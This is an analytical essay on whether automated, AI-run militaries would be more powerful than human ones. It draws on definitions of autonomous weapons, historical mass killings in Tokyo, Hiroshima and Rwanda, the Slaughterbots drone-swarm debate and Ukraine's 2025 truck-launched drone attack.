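# Would AI Make Militaries More Powerful? Automated Forces Compared with Human Ones

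## What is being compared when people compare human and automated militaries?

An automated military is a force in which machines do most of the fighting, support and planning, under the orders of a few people. No country has one, but many have parts of one, such as guns that fire on incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's order, drones that keep flying at a target after the radio link fails, and software that sorts satellite images and suggests what to strike. People disagree sharply about what would change if a country combined such parts into a fully automated military. Some think very little would, because armies can already kill as many people as anyone could want them to. Others expect one of the largest changes in the history of war and government, because every army so far has consisted of people, who sometimes panic, run away or refuse orders.

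Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain that critics of "military AI" rarely specify which systems they mean, even though an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. The terms "weapon", "autonomous" and "powerful" cause similar confusion.

### Weapons and their operators

Conventional weapons are weapons that are not nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological. Those four kinds are called weapons of mass destruction (a radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). The classification depends on how a weapon works rather than how many people it kills, so a large bomb full of ordinary explosive is conventional, as is a rifle.

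Weapons also differ in who steers and fires them. The person holding a rifle aims and fires it. A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, and a person steers and fires it from a distance, as with a piloted drone, whose pilot watches through its camera. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Any of these could be conventional or not, though the debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about conventional ones.

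That last definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the American military develops and fields such weapons. Its glossary covers any weapon system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been dropped, but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pentagon's definition as the most cited.

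The important word in the definition is "select". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, explains that an engagement is a sequence of actions that ends with an attack, and machines have long performed parts of that sequence. A weapon that tracks a target, times the shot and steers itself to the point of impact is still semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. The person may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a type of tank is not enough. So a drone is semi-autonomous when someone sends it to attack the six tanks beside a bridge, and autonomous when its mission is to hit any tank of a certain model within ten miles.

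The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships, is an ordinary example of an autonomous weapon. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, a sailor switches on the algorithm, and the gun targets and fires on them by itself. The Pentagon calls a weapon like this "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop it, but still counts it as autonomous because it can keep firing without that person. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

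Missiles that find their own targets are harder to classify. Suppose a pilot believes that an enemy radar stands on a certain hill and fires a radar-homing missile at it. Partway there, the missile's seeker switches on, detects a radar and guides the missile into it. Nobody supervises the flight, and nobody can call the missile back if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. Horowitz still classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, also homes in on radars, but it searches an area for them rather than being assigned a particular one. Noah Tan considers it arguably autonomous in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security). The two weapons do much the same thing in their last seconds, but they differ in whether a person had a particular radar in mind beforehand.

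This makes the boundary rather vague. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks one at a time are still carrying out the brigade's choice or making their own. Rules of use also matter as much as engineering. The arms company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Tan cites.

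People often describe the same distinctions by a person's place in a decision loop. A human is "in the loop" when a person selects each target, "on the loop" when a person can watch and halt the weapon, and "out of the loop" when the weapon runs without either kind of control. Even in the last case, someone decided to activate it. American policy allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and describes a Senate committee's attempt to add detail, such as a way to intervene and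 records of how the system chose its targets. When comparing whole militaries, the important differences are how many people still exercise judgment and how far removed they are from individual attacks.

### Lethal autonomy and operational autonomy

Public debate about "killer robots" is mostly about lethal autonomy, a machine's ability to make the final decision to attack. An automated military would need operational autonomy, the much broader ability of a force to supply, repair, deploy and direct itself without people.

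A system can easily have lethal autonomy without operational autonomy, or the reverse. The Phalanx has only lethal autonomy, since sailors load it, repair it and run the ship that carries it. A convoy of self-driving supply trucks would have some operational autonomy but no lethal autonomy. Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the trucks, because it excludes unarmed vehicles. That exclusion is reasonable in rules about the use of force, but it makes the directive a poor guide to how automated a military has become.

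In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that in the war in Ukraine it takes three to six people to score a single hit with a small piloted drone. Each drone in the mission has a pilot. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. A drone with lethal autonomy would not need the pilot, and perhaps not the commander either. It would still need the engineer, as well as the people who built the drone, drove it to the front and fed everyone involved.

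Militaries also rely on staff officers to gather reports, assign targets and keep friendly aircraft out of each other's way. Software increasingly does this work as well. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right whenever it can select and engage targets without an operator, because the decision to strike will be made in the software rather than in the drone. Wood and colleagues consider a wider range of work, covering intelligence processing, target recommendation, logistics, the development of tactics and office administration. A military could use AI in all of these areas and still employ people in each, so the presence of AI in a department does not show that the department could run without its staff.

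### Destructive reach and usable force

Destructive reach is how much a force could destroy, and at what distance, if its weapons were used as intended. Usable force is the part of that reach an actor can use to pursue its aims without destroying what it wants or provoking ruinous retaliation.

Usable force depends on the aim, which makes it much harder to measure than a stockpile. Suppose a country with several hundred nuclear missiles wants to seize a neighbour's port. Using the missiles would wreck the port. It would also ruin the attacker if the neighbour has a secure second strike, meaning that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing the best attack an enemy can make. For this aim, the country's usable force may be only its infantry and landing ships. For another aim, such as deterring an invasion, the missiles might be its most useful weapons.

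There is a further condition in the word "employ". Somebody, or something, has to carry out the order.

### The two arguments

The case that AI adds little can go by the name of the reach argument:

1. What matters about military power is how much it can destroy.
2. Existing weapons can already destroy as much as anyone could have a use for. Nuclear weapons can do it quickly, conventional weapons more slowly, and even simple weapons can do it if enough people take them up.
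3. Putting AI in place of the people who operate these weapons does not raise that limit.
4. Therefore AI adds nothing that matters to military power.

The opposing case, the operator argument, starts from the people:

1. Weapons do nothing until someone supplies, moves, aims and fires them, so every leader's force has depended on many other people.
2. Those people may fail through fatigue or fear. They may also balk, either by refusal (not carrying out an order because they judge it wrong or unlawful) or by defection (abandoning, or turning against, the leader they serve).
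3. Machines that could do both the fighting and the work behind it would remove this dependence.
4. A force that does not depend on the cooperation of many people differs in kind from one that does.
5. Therefore an automated military would differ in kind from every military so far.

Most of these claims are compatible. A ruler might have an arsenal that could destroy every city on the continent and still face a revolt in the capital. The arsenal is no help, because the ruler wants to go on governing the capital. The ruler instead needs tens of thousands of soldiers and police to clear the streets when ordered, and they might refuse. If machines that would obey replaced them, the ruler could destroy no more than before but could now count on clearing the streets. This fits both the reach argument, which is about how much the arsenal can destroy, and the operator argument, which is about how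 much the ruler depends on people.

The conflict comes from the reach argument's opening premise, that destruction is what matters. Without it, the rest of the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that AI adds nothing to destructive reach, which a believer in the operator argument can accept. But someone whose main fear is the end of civilisation may reasonably care more about the upper limit of destruction than about who can clear a street. The operator argument also has a weak point, in its third premise. The imaginary ruler's machines obey and keep themselves running by assumption, but real ones would have to be built, and somebody would have to check that they obey.

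### Four measures

"More powerful" can therefore mean at least four things, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

1. How much can the force destroy? This is destructive reach, and the reach argument uses no other measure.

2. How selectively and how cheaply can it destroy? Bombers in the Second World War could miss by miles. Discussing a recent strike on a Hezbollah compound, Schneider guessed that the methods of that war would have killed tens of thousands of people where the actual attack killed 50 or 100, and Horowitz added that it would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft. Both forces can destroy the compound, but a government might order one attack and never consider the other. The US government's public case for autonomy in weapons, in a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, is also about accuracy and fewer civilian deaths.

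3. How many people must take part? An honest count includes the mechanics, drivers and planners as well as whoever pulls the trigger. It should also separate the people who give orders from the people whose work the force cannot do without, since either group could bring it to a halt.

4. How reliably does the force carry out orders? For soldiers the threats are exhaustion, fear, refusal and defection. Machines bring others, among them common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many units at once because they share software or data. The right comparison is with soldiers as they are. Horowitz's version has a weapon on one side and an 18-year-old on a fifth cigarette on the other.

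Reliability is the hardest of the four to define, because armies do not always want literal obedience. Hepworth and colleagues describe "mission command", a philosophy that most Western militaries profess, in which the commander states the purpose and the desired end, and subordinates work out how to get there, departing from the plan when circumstances change. By this standard, a soldier who follows an order exactly after the reason for it has vanished has failed. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles behind mission command. Reliability also depends on whose orders a machine follows, since one that obeys anyone with the password may carry out orders consistently and still be dangerous. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year, and Small Wars Journal (2026) lists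 making autonomous weapons respect the chain of command among the aims of the review.

### Present systems and future AI

Both arguments also shift between existing machines and possible future ones. Claims about present systems can be checked against tests and recent wars, in which automation has so far taken over parts of the work of fighting. Horowitz describes a system that is now feasible. Engineers train an image classifier on a very good set of pictures of one kind of tank and load it into a flying munition, which searches an area until it finds a match. He thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were not ready for such a role, and so did Anthropic, the AI company then in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Such judgments are useful, but they go out of date quickly.

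Claims about future AI are usually conditional. They are about what would follow if AI systems outperformed human experts at nearly everything a military does, from repairing engines and planning campaigns to designing weapons. Battlefield records cannot directly confirm or refute such claims. The poor performance of a current drone is also weak evidence against them, just as an impressive drone does not show that an army could do without its mechanics.

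The full operator argument is about the future, because it requires operational autonomy and not just lethal autonomy. A weaker form already applies wherever a machine takes over a job that a person might have botched or declined. The third premise of the reach argument also depends on what future AI can do. If advanced AI could invent new weapons, or find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces, the limit on what a state can destroy, or can destroy and still survive, might change. Only the premise about existing weapons needs no forecast about AI, since those weapons have existed for decades, and some for centuries.

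## Do existing weapons already give the same destructive reach?

The claim that existing weapons can already destroy as much as anyone could have a use for is the easiest part of the reach argument to defend. Nine countries held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its latest yearbook. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use. Some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

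These figures are estimates, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases mainly on each country's known forces and on the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made. Estimating became harder in February 2026, when New START expired, because Russia and the United States had declared their long-range nuclear deployments under that treaty. But an error of several hundred warheads would not change the argument. If 2,100 warheads, about a sixth of the world's total, each killed 70,000 people, a low estimate of the death toll at Hiroshima, they would kill 147 million. This calculation is very crude, since planners aim many warheads at silos and airfields rather than cities, and most modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Still, it is hard to think of a war aim that would require more destruction than that.

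The sceptic can make the same point without nuclear weapons, because people have killed on an enormous scale with firebombs and with farm tools.

### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Rwanda

In early March 1945, American B-29 bombers failed for the eighth time to knock out an aircraft-engine factory on the edge of Tokyo. On missions since late January, between 0 and 17 per cent of the bombs had landed within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, according to the official American history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, then changed tactics and sent them in low at night to set fire to a densely populated district of workshops and homes.

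On the night of 9 March, 334 American bombers took off for Tokyo. Sams (2015), in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*, writes that 279 of them dropped 1,665 tons of incendiaries in less than three hours. The city's fire chief later said the fires were out of control within thirty minutes. They burned 15.8 square miles and left about a million people homeless. The official toll was 83,793 dead, though Sams puts it above 100,000. The Americans lost 14 aircraft.

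LeMay did all this with existing bombers and bombs, but his target was very flammable. About 103,000 people lived in each square mile, mostly in houses of wood, bamboo and plaster. The same bombs would have done less damage to a city of brick and concrete. The defenders also expected the bombers to come in high.

Five months later, a single aircraft did comparable harm in Hiroshima. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Wellerstein (2020) explains that estimates of the dead differ by a factor of about two. In a longer article excerpted by the history site Bunk, he describes two clusters of estimates, one around 70,000 from counts made in the 1940s and one around 140,000 from a 1977 re-estimate.

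The Rwandan genocide of 1994 did not depend on bombs or aircraft. After the president was assassinated on 6 April, officials of the Hutu-led government began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. The campaign killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, and a later government census put the dead at more than a million. A Rwandan government study attributed 37.9 per cent of the deaths to machetes, 16.8 per cent to clubs and 14.8 per cent to firearms, though nobody can verify these figures.

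Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, or about one in six or seven adult Hutu men. He interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had pleaded guilty, and asked how many people had joined their attack and how many localities the group came from. The average was 22 attackers per *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. He multiplied this by the roughly 5,850 cellules where he judged that genocide had occurred, then adjusted for soldiers, for changes in the groups over time and for places with few attacks.

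A later study used court records instead of interviews and produced a slightly higher estimate. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched records from about 1.6 million trials in the gacaca courts, which the government set up to try suspects. They estimated that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of violence. Some other researchers' estimates exceed 400,000.

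Rough figures for the three cases follow. The Tokyo aircrew figure assumes about 11 men per bomber, the usual crew, though some gunners were left behind to save weight.

| | Tokyo, March 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Rwanda, April–July 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 84,000 to over 100,000 | 70,000 to 140,000 | 500,000 to over 1 million |
| Time taken | Under three hours of bombing; fires until mid-morning | One explosion; many victims died later of injuries and radiation | About 100 days |
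| Weapons | Incendiary bombs | One atomic bomb | Machetes, clubs, guns, grenades |
| People at the scene of the attack | About 3,000 aircrew | 12 aboard the bomber | Roughly 200,000 |
| People behind them | Ground crews, planners, factory workers | Over 500,000 in the bomb project alone | Officials, militia trainers, broadcasters |
| Left standing | About three-quarters of the city's buildings | About a third of the city's buildings | Most towns and farmland, with widespread looting and some arson |

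### Were weapons or people the constraint?

The number of people needed depends heavily on who is counted. Twelve men delivered the Hiroshima bomb, but the Manhattan Project, which built it, employed more than 500,000 people over five years, according to the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*. That is more than twice Straus's estimate of the number of killers in Rwanda. Dividing the Hiroshima dead by the project's workforce would be misleading, because the project also produced other bombs and the means to make many more. Even so, the atomic bomb reduced the number of people who had to be willing to kill much more than it reduced the number who had to work. Most of the project's employees did ordinary industrial jobs and did not know what they were helping to make.

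In Rwanda, nearly every participant in the violence had to kill or stand beside people who were killing. Only one of the prisoners Straus surveyed said he had attacked alone. They admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each, which is probably too low for the perpetrators as a whole, since the sample left out many of the worst. In an illustrative calculation, Straus supposes that 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate. They would account for only a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and perhaps 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would account for the rest. Human Rights Watch also found that perpetrators differed greatly in how many people they killed, from soldiers who fired machine guns into crowds to groups with clubs who together killed one person.

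Better weapons and more practised killers made a difference, but the organisers still needed large numbers of people to take part. They prepared lists of victims, broadcast incitement, trained militias and worked through a dense local administration. Attackers murdered Hutu who refused to join in. Straus cites the historian Alison Des Forges, who wrote that tens of thousands of people took part "quickly and easily" and hundreds of thousands did so reluctantly. He also found one commune under government control, Giti, where genocide did not occur.

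A sceptic can point out that in this history a government bent on slaughter found about 200,000 helpers within weeks, in a poor country, and didn't need robots. Someone who accepts the operator argument can answer that the government did need those helpers, and had to do a great deal of work to persuade, organise and coerce them, which a leader with machines could have skipped.

The sceptic's use of Rwanda has a selection problem. Rwanda shows that a government can find enough people willing to kill, but not how often governments fail to. If a leader wants a massacre but cannot find enough people to carry it out, there are no mass graves and often no written order. Rwanda is therefore strong evidence that killing on this scale does not require advanced weapons, but much weaker evidence that human reluctance is rarely an obstacle.

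### The case that AI weapons are nothing special

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, warned in an open letter that cheap, mass-produced autonomous weapons would end up with terrorists, warlords and dictators, who would use them for assassination, oppression and ethnic cleansing. One reply is that such people already do these things. They rarely have trouble finding followers who will commit atrocities, and those who want indiscriminate destruction can turn to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most proposed autonomous weapons would suit that purpose poorly, because they are designed to hit particular targets.

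This argument is persuasive when applied to a dictator with an obedient army and a stock of nerve gas, but less so when applied to a terrorist group, which usually has no such stock, or to a rich man with few followers. He might be able to buy an automated force, though he could never recruit a human one. Homemade bombs already let small groups do serious damage, but nobody can hold a town with them.

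Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made a more general case after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts called for a UN ban on autonomous weapons in 2017. He argues that modern killing is already procedural. An officer or observer requests artillery fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Nobody in this process considers whether the killing is right. Several other supposedly new features of autonomous weapons also have precedents. Remotely controlled vehicles would also keep soldiers out of danger, and someone who tampered with an ordinary guided bomb could also kill many civilians.

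Bogosian's description of the artillery is a useful corrective to the idea that every soldier is a moral check on his commander. But the artillery he describes still depends on many people, each with a narrow job. Perhaps none of them reflects on the whole operation, yet the gun can't be fired unless they all cooperate.

In the discussion beneath his essay, one participant feared that autonomous weapons, such as insect-sized drones, might eventually become the cheapest means of mass destruction. Someone replied that anyone can already kill a person for a quarter, the price of a bullet. The counterargument was that labour is the main cost of killing someone with a bullet, and autonomous weapons would reduce that labour. The Rwandan genocide supports the counterargument, because machetes were cheap and common there, and the organisers put most of their effort into getting people to use them.

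### When destruction is no use

Even if AI left the upper limit on destruction where it is, it might still add to military power.

In March 1945 LeMay's crews could burn 16 square miles of Tokyo, but they could not reliably hit a factory. A guided bomb would not have raised the limit on what he could destroy, but it would have let his crews destroy the engine factory that eight missions, some of them under his predecessor, had failed to knock out. He might have burned the 16 square miles anyway, because American planners also wanted to destroy the small workshops scattered among the houses there. A technology can therefore add to military power without raising the limit on destruction. Otherwise, every guided weapon since the war would have added nothing, which few people who study war would accept.

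The gap between destructive reach and usable force is widest for nuclear weapons. Using them destroys what a conqueror wants and invites retaliation from the victim or possibly its allies. They also cannot kill one official without killing the people nearby.

Russia's war in Ukraine fits this pattern. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile. Its new Oreshnik missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired it at Ukraine several times, most recently in May 2026, and always with conventional warheads. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation cannot explain this restraint. Russia's leaders may fear a Western response, the loss of friendly governments, or fallout on land they want to keep, but the evidence available to outsiders does not settle which. Any of these fears would limit how much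 of its arsenal Russia is willing to use.

India has about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170, according to the country table in SIPRI (2026), but the weapons they could actually use when they fought in May 2025 were conventional. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and then both governments took steps to avoid escalation. India's attacks show that conventional force also carries some of the dangers of nuclear weapons, because even a perfectly accurate strike can risk a ruinous war if it hits something the enemy cannot bear to lose.

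When the United States bombed Tokyo and Hiroshima, it wanted Japan to surrender and did not need either city intact. Japan also had no comparable way to retaliate. The United States could therefore use almost all of its destructive reach, which nuclear powers today can rarely do.

The organisers of Rwanda's genocide wanted to kill Tutsi who lived among Hutu. A large bomb would have been nearly useless for this because it would have killed both. Their campaign was selective because people picked out the victims at roadblocks, in house-to-house searches and among neighbours. It also left property intact to steal, and Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that the courts found more than 600,000 people guilty of property crimes alone. But the killing did not achieve the organisers' aim of staying in power. The rebels fighting the government won the war and swore in their own government on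 19 July.

A sceptic could fairly reply that guided missiles and piloted drones are already precise, so states had the military benefits of precision before AI. That is surely right for some purposes. A government that wants to destroy one radar station or kill one general, and knows where to find the target, may gain little from a machine that could choose targets for itself.

But anyone who makes this reply has given up the original argument, because they accept that something besides the limit on destruction matters and claim only that existing weapons supply that too. The question is then how much of it existing weapons supply, and their precision is limited by the number of people needed to use it. Somebody must work out where to send a guided missile, and Bondar and Mande estimate that a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people per hit. A state using such weapons can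 pick out ten people far more easily than ten thousand, because the staff it needs grows with the number of targets. Rwanda's government targeted people on the larger scale by using a mass of ordinary people who could identify their neighbours. If machines could do that work reliably, they would add to usable force even if they never destroyed anything that existing weapons could not.

### Cheaper weapons

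AI might also change military power by making existing kinds of weapons cheaper to design and build. This could happen even if people still aimed and fired every weapon.

Nuclear missile programmes have plenty of room to save time and money. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, which will replace America's land-based nuclear missiles, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than originally projected. They blame poor work by contractors and unrealistic cost forecasts. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 badly damaged its launch site. Both countries have had these problems despite decades of experience building such missiles. If AI improved the engineering and project management, they could save years of work and a lot of money, but it would hardly change how much either could destroy, since both missiles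 replace older ones.

The effect could be much larger for countries and groups that lack such weapons. The reach argument is based on what "existing weapons" can do, regardless of who owns them. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, North Korea has perhaps 60, and most countries have none. If a known weapon became cheaper, a newcomer could destroy more than before, even though the most that anyone in the world could destroy would stay the same. This would increase the newcomer's destructive reach, so the sceptic cannot dismiss it as a mere change in precision or convenience.

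How much easier AI could make it to build a weapon depends on what makes that weapon hard to build. Much of the Manhattan Project's labour went into building and running enormous plants, which would still have been needed even if a machine had supplied all the scientists' knowledge. Expertise is a bigger obstacle for some other weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had ample money and wanted to kill on a huge scale. It killed fewer than 20 people in that attack, in part because its members did not understand the weapons they were trying to make. AI that made up for missing expertise would help a group like that more than a government that already has an arsenal.

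Lower costs would mostly let a country build more conventional weapons. A country at war can run out of missiles, shells and drones long before it runs out of targets, so a country that could build twice as many for the same money could fight for longer, with weapons it can actually use.

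## How few people could wield a large automated force?

A country that doubles its fleet of piloted drones needs about twice as many pilots. If the drones flew themselves, it might need hardly any more people. Campaigners against autonomous weapons regard this as one of the weapons' worst dangers. The campaign website *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* states that the harm someone can do with them "depends solely on the quantity" in the arsenal. It also states that one person could activate a whole swarm, in which case a small terrorist group could have the striking power of an army.

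This claim is only about launching weapons. A force also has to build them, bring them within range and, if they are reusable, repair them. How few people could wield a large force depends mostly on how much of that work people still have to do.

### The *Slaughterbots* dispute

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film set in the near future. An executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

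Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, replied the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that engineers could build such a drone, but thought the rest of the story needed four further assumptions. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces his list, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
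2. Nobody has an effective defence against them.
3. Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but doubted they could ever do it on a massive scale.

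Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in a January 2018 article, which the blog page *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They argued that a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons because the weapons do not need individual supervision, and that this makes them scalable weapons of mass destruction. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production, though each one still needed a radio link. In 2016, three American fighter jets had released 103 unarmed Perdix drones, which coordinated their flight with one another.

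On defences, they replied that British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective after nine months of the Blitz and 40,000 bomber sorties. They also wrote that small autonomous drones would probably cost less than AK-47s, and that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of the drones "if they were available on the black market".

That last condition assumes much of what Scharre had disputed, since he expected governments to keep such weapons off the black market. The Blitz is also an awkward example, because it shows that a city can survive an attack that it mostly fails to intercept. Britain shot down few bombers, and the bombing killed about 43,000 civilians. That was roughly one per sortie, a number kept down partly because people took shelter. The central argument about numbers is stronger, since autonomy does remove the limit set by the number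 of pilots if the drones exist and are within range.

In his last response, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre thought it unlikely that groups other than states would carry out attacks on a scale that deserved to be called "weapons of mass destruction". Attackers had recently sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. Scharre expected larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms. He observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, as much for political and institutional reasons as for engineering ones.

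### An attack from a shipping container

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many others with very little support. An ordinary general needs an army to do that. His definition would cover a drone swarm carrying ordinary explosives, which the usual definition leaves out. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute also favours including armed autonomous swarms, partly because an attacker could pass any threshold of deaths by adding more drones.

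Aguirre supposed that a mass-produced killer drone might cost $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He thought the drones could plausibly fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

Aguirre's figures imply 200,000 drones. A more recent essay, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, estimates that about 82,700 very small drones would fit in a container, so 200,000 would need three containers. In Tegmark's version, which War on the Rocks quotes, a million drones leave the back of a single truck. By the same essay's estimate of how many fit in a truck, a million would need about 25 trucks. Neither correction weakens the argument much, because 25 trucks still need few drivers.

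Kyle Bogosian, the former artilleryman who considers autonomous weapons less novel than their critics do, replied to Aguirre with a more serious objection, which is that the drones have to get from the container to their victims. A $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres. Only about 600 people live within that distance of any one spot in a district with 20,000 residents per square kilometre, so nearly all of Aguirre's 200,000 drones would have nobody to attack. Consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost between several hundred and several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, Aguirre's $40 million becomes $400 million.

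Bogosian then guessed that small drones would average 20 kilometres an hour among buildings, so they would take half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres. If they attacked immediately, the explosions would alert people, who would warn others by phone. If they waited until they had all spread out, people would notice the sky filling with drones. Most people are already inside a building or a vehicle, and the rest would need to shelter only until the batteries ran out, probably within minutes. An attacker could shorten the flights by using several containers, but would then have to coordinate them. Bogosian also doubted that a non-state group could obtain hundreds of thousands of such drones.

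Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative. It depended on attackers' technology improving little, and on defenders being willing and able to protect every soft target. Even if Bogosian was right, countermeasures and fear would be a considerable burden. But Aguirre agreed with him about terrorists. Aguirre thought the much greater danger of attacks that kill a thousand people or more came from smaller states that make or buy the weapons, though rogue groups might later get some.

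This concession narrows the original claim a good deal. A small state that builds 200,000 drones has factories, engineers and an army to guard them. Its leader might need only a few people on the day of the attack, but would have needed thousands beforehand.

*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* disputes Bogosian's view that the danger would pass in minutes, because drones could land and lie in wait. It also predicts that killing indiscriminately will require less sophisticated software than fighting soldiers does. One reader objected that anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately can already use gas or a siege. Another pointed out that terrorists like truck attacks because they are simple, while a third thought Hezbollah, which gets weapons from Iran, would want and use such drones. The disagreement among these readers fits Aguirre's revised view that the most likely users are states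 and groups that states supply.

### Drones in the trucks

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine carried out an attack that resembled the container scenario. Trucks carrying wooden cabins stopped near Russian air bases thousands of kilometres apart. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and small drones flew out and struck parked bombers.

Ukraine used 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved", according to the President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025). The drones were therefore not autonomous in the sense that worried Aguirre. *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (Tyshchenko, 2025) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that the operation took one year, six months and nine days from the start of planning.

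Kateryna Bondar reconstructs the operation in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive payloads into Russia and hid the drones in the cabins. They hired Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, and told them where to park. Pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, and autopilot software kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. Image recognition may have helped the pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone completed an attack by itself.

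Zelensky claimed the drones had hit more than 40 aircraft. American officials thought they had hit about 20 and destroyed ten of those. Ukraine used between three and six pilots for each aircraft hit, depending on whose count is right.

The attack supports Aguirre on delivery, because the trucks crossed Russia without anyone discovering their cargo. It also suggests that Bogosian's figure for speed is too low, at least for larger drones in open country. Ukraine's model can reach about 150 kilometres an hour, and one truck stopped seven kilometres from its target, less than three minutes away at that speed. But these drones were much bigger than the ones in *Slaughterbots*, and each cabin held only about 36. Ukraine also had some of the trouble that Bogosian expected from using several launch points. One truck caught fire and exploded before its drones could attack, and at another base the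 drones burned only grass.

Autonomy could have replaced most of the 117 pilots, but they were probably the easiest people in the operation to find, since Ukraine has many drone pilots and these worked from safety. The agents who set up a business in Russia, assembled the cabins and hired the drivers would have been harder to replace. Public accounts do not give the number of these agents.

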